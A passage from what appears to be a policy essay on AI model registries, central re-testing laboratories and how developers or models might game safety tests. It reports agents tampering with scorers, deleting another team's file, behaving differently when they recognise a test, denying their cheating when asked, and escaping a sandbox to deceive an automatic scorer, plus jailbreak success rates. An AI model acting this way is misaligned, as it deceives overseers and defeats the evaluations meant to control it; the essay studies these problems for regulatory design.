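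Registries could make these explanations easier to check by requiring a sealed copy of every approved model. If the copy passes the laboratory's test, the developer has probably changed the version on sale. If the copy fails the laboratory's test but passes under the registry's conditions, the conditions explain the gap. The laboratory should then test more of registry C's models, because one bad result might come from one bad approval. Even consistent leniency would not prove a race unless records also showed that the registry had loosened its conditions in response to a rival.

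### Gray Swan's comparison of AI agents

The security company Gray Swan provided a real example of a shared test for AI models in December 2026, when it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

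The test covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the difference between it and GPT-6.2 Astra could be partly chance. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is much too large for chance to explain.

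This is good evidence that the models behave differently under the same conditions, but it isn't evidence of a race, because the tracker doesn't record what any developer decided or whether it was responding to a rival. No registry approved these models under a common cap on cheating, so there was no official setting for a developer or tester to quietly loosen.

The differences within companies also make it unlikely that a race explains the whole spread. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Google faces the same rivals with all three. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, since customers want agents to do the work they ask for, but much less commercial reason to stop a model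 from helping a customer make a weapon.

A low cheating rate also does not show that a developer is careful in general. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A registry that used only one of these tests could rank the same developer near the top or near the bottom, depending on which it chose.

Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological misuse are closer to the running example. They measure how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be compared with a 1% cap on ordinary prompts, because Gray Swan uses attacks designed to defeat the safeguards. But if two registries had approved these models under the same rule, the gap would be a good reason to look at how each registry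 had tested its model.

Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A public laboratory would not depend on sales to developers for income, but it could face political pressure.

### How far published reasons help

If registries must explain their departures from the shared rules, as some technical standards require, outsiders can check the explanations. For example, a registry that blames slow inspections on a staff shortage should speed up once it has hired more people. If registries must also say in advance what evidence would make them reverse a decision, they will find it harder to invent a new reason later.

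A reason such as "our public accepts more risk" is almost impossible to disprove, so the central standard could disallow it for settings where the harm crosses borders. The standard could still allow evidence that a test wrongly rejects safe models, because other registries can check that evidence and adopt the same correction.

Publishing exemptions also has a drawback, because developers can use the list to choose where to apply. Regulators should therefore combine the registry's explanations with consequences, such as a rule that an exempted model must also pass the central test before it can be sold in other jurisdictions.

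### When models or developers adapt to the test

Central re-testing works only if models behave in the laboratory as they do for customers. Some models can recognise a test and act more cautiously during it. If the 38-failure model did this, the laboratory might count only 10 failures and clear it. Five more laboratories might clear it too if it also recognised their tests, so agreement between testers doesn't prove that a model is safe.

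Models can also interfere with the tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, and about 1,200 agents exchanged messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A laboratory that recorded only the final score could mistake successful cheating for a good result, so its staff need to examine what the model did during the test.

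The laboratory could make a test harder to recognise by buying access through an ordinary customer account and copying the style of real requests. It could also compare its results with a sample of real conversations, if privacy rules allowed. A large gap would suggest that the model behaves differently when tested, although the gap may also arise because real customers ask different questions.

Developers who know the test's 1,000 prompts can train a model to refuse those and little else. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. When a laboratory tests a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to see the prompts, so the laboratory needs a steady supply of new ones.

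New prompts can also reveal this kind of training. A model that fails 0.5% of the old prompts and 3% of the new ones may have been trained on the old list, or the new prompts may just be harder. One way to check is to run both sets on a model finished before the old list was written, since it can't have been trained on either. If that model fails both at about the same rate, the new prompts are probably no harder.

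### Reviewing the limits

A scheduled review lets registries correct a bad rule together instead of each loosening it on its own. If four of five registries are ignoring the same textbook answers, the centre can remove the prompts that elicit them for everyone. Any registry that still departs from the rule after that will need to give a different reason.

The review needs the re-test results as well as the published settings. If every registry publishes 1% but the laboratory keeps finding rates near 3%, the centre should tighten the testing before it considers a lower cap, because lenient registries could evade a lower cap just as easily.

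Registries that all want more business could also use reviews to press jointly for a laxer shared floor, presenting their own departures as proof that the old one was unrealistic. The laboratory's evidence would help the centre resist this, especially if the registries neither fund the laboratory nor choose its director.

An annual review, like the European Banking Authority's comparison of banks, may be too slow for AI. Gray Swan's newest reports cover five models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. The centre could keep a yearly schedule but review sooner if re-tests find several models well above the cap, or if a new attack method defeats safeguards that had passed earlier tests.
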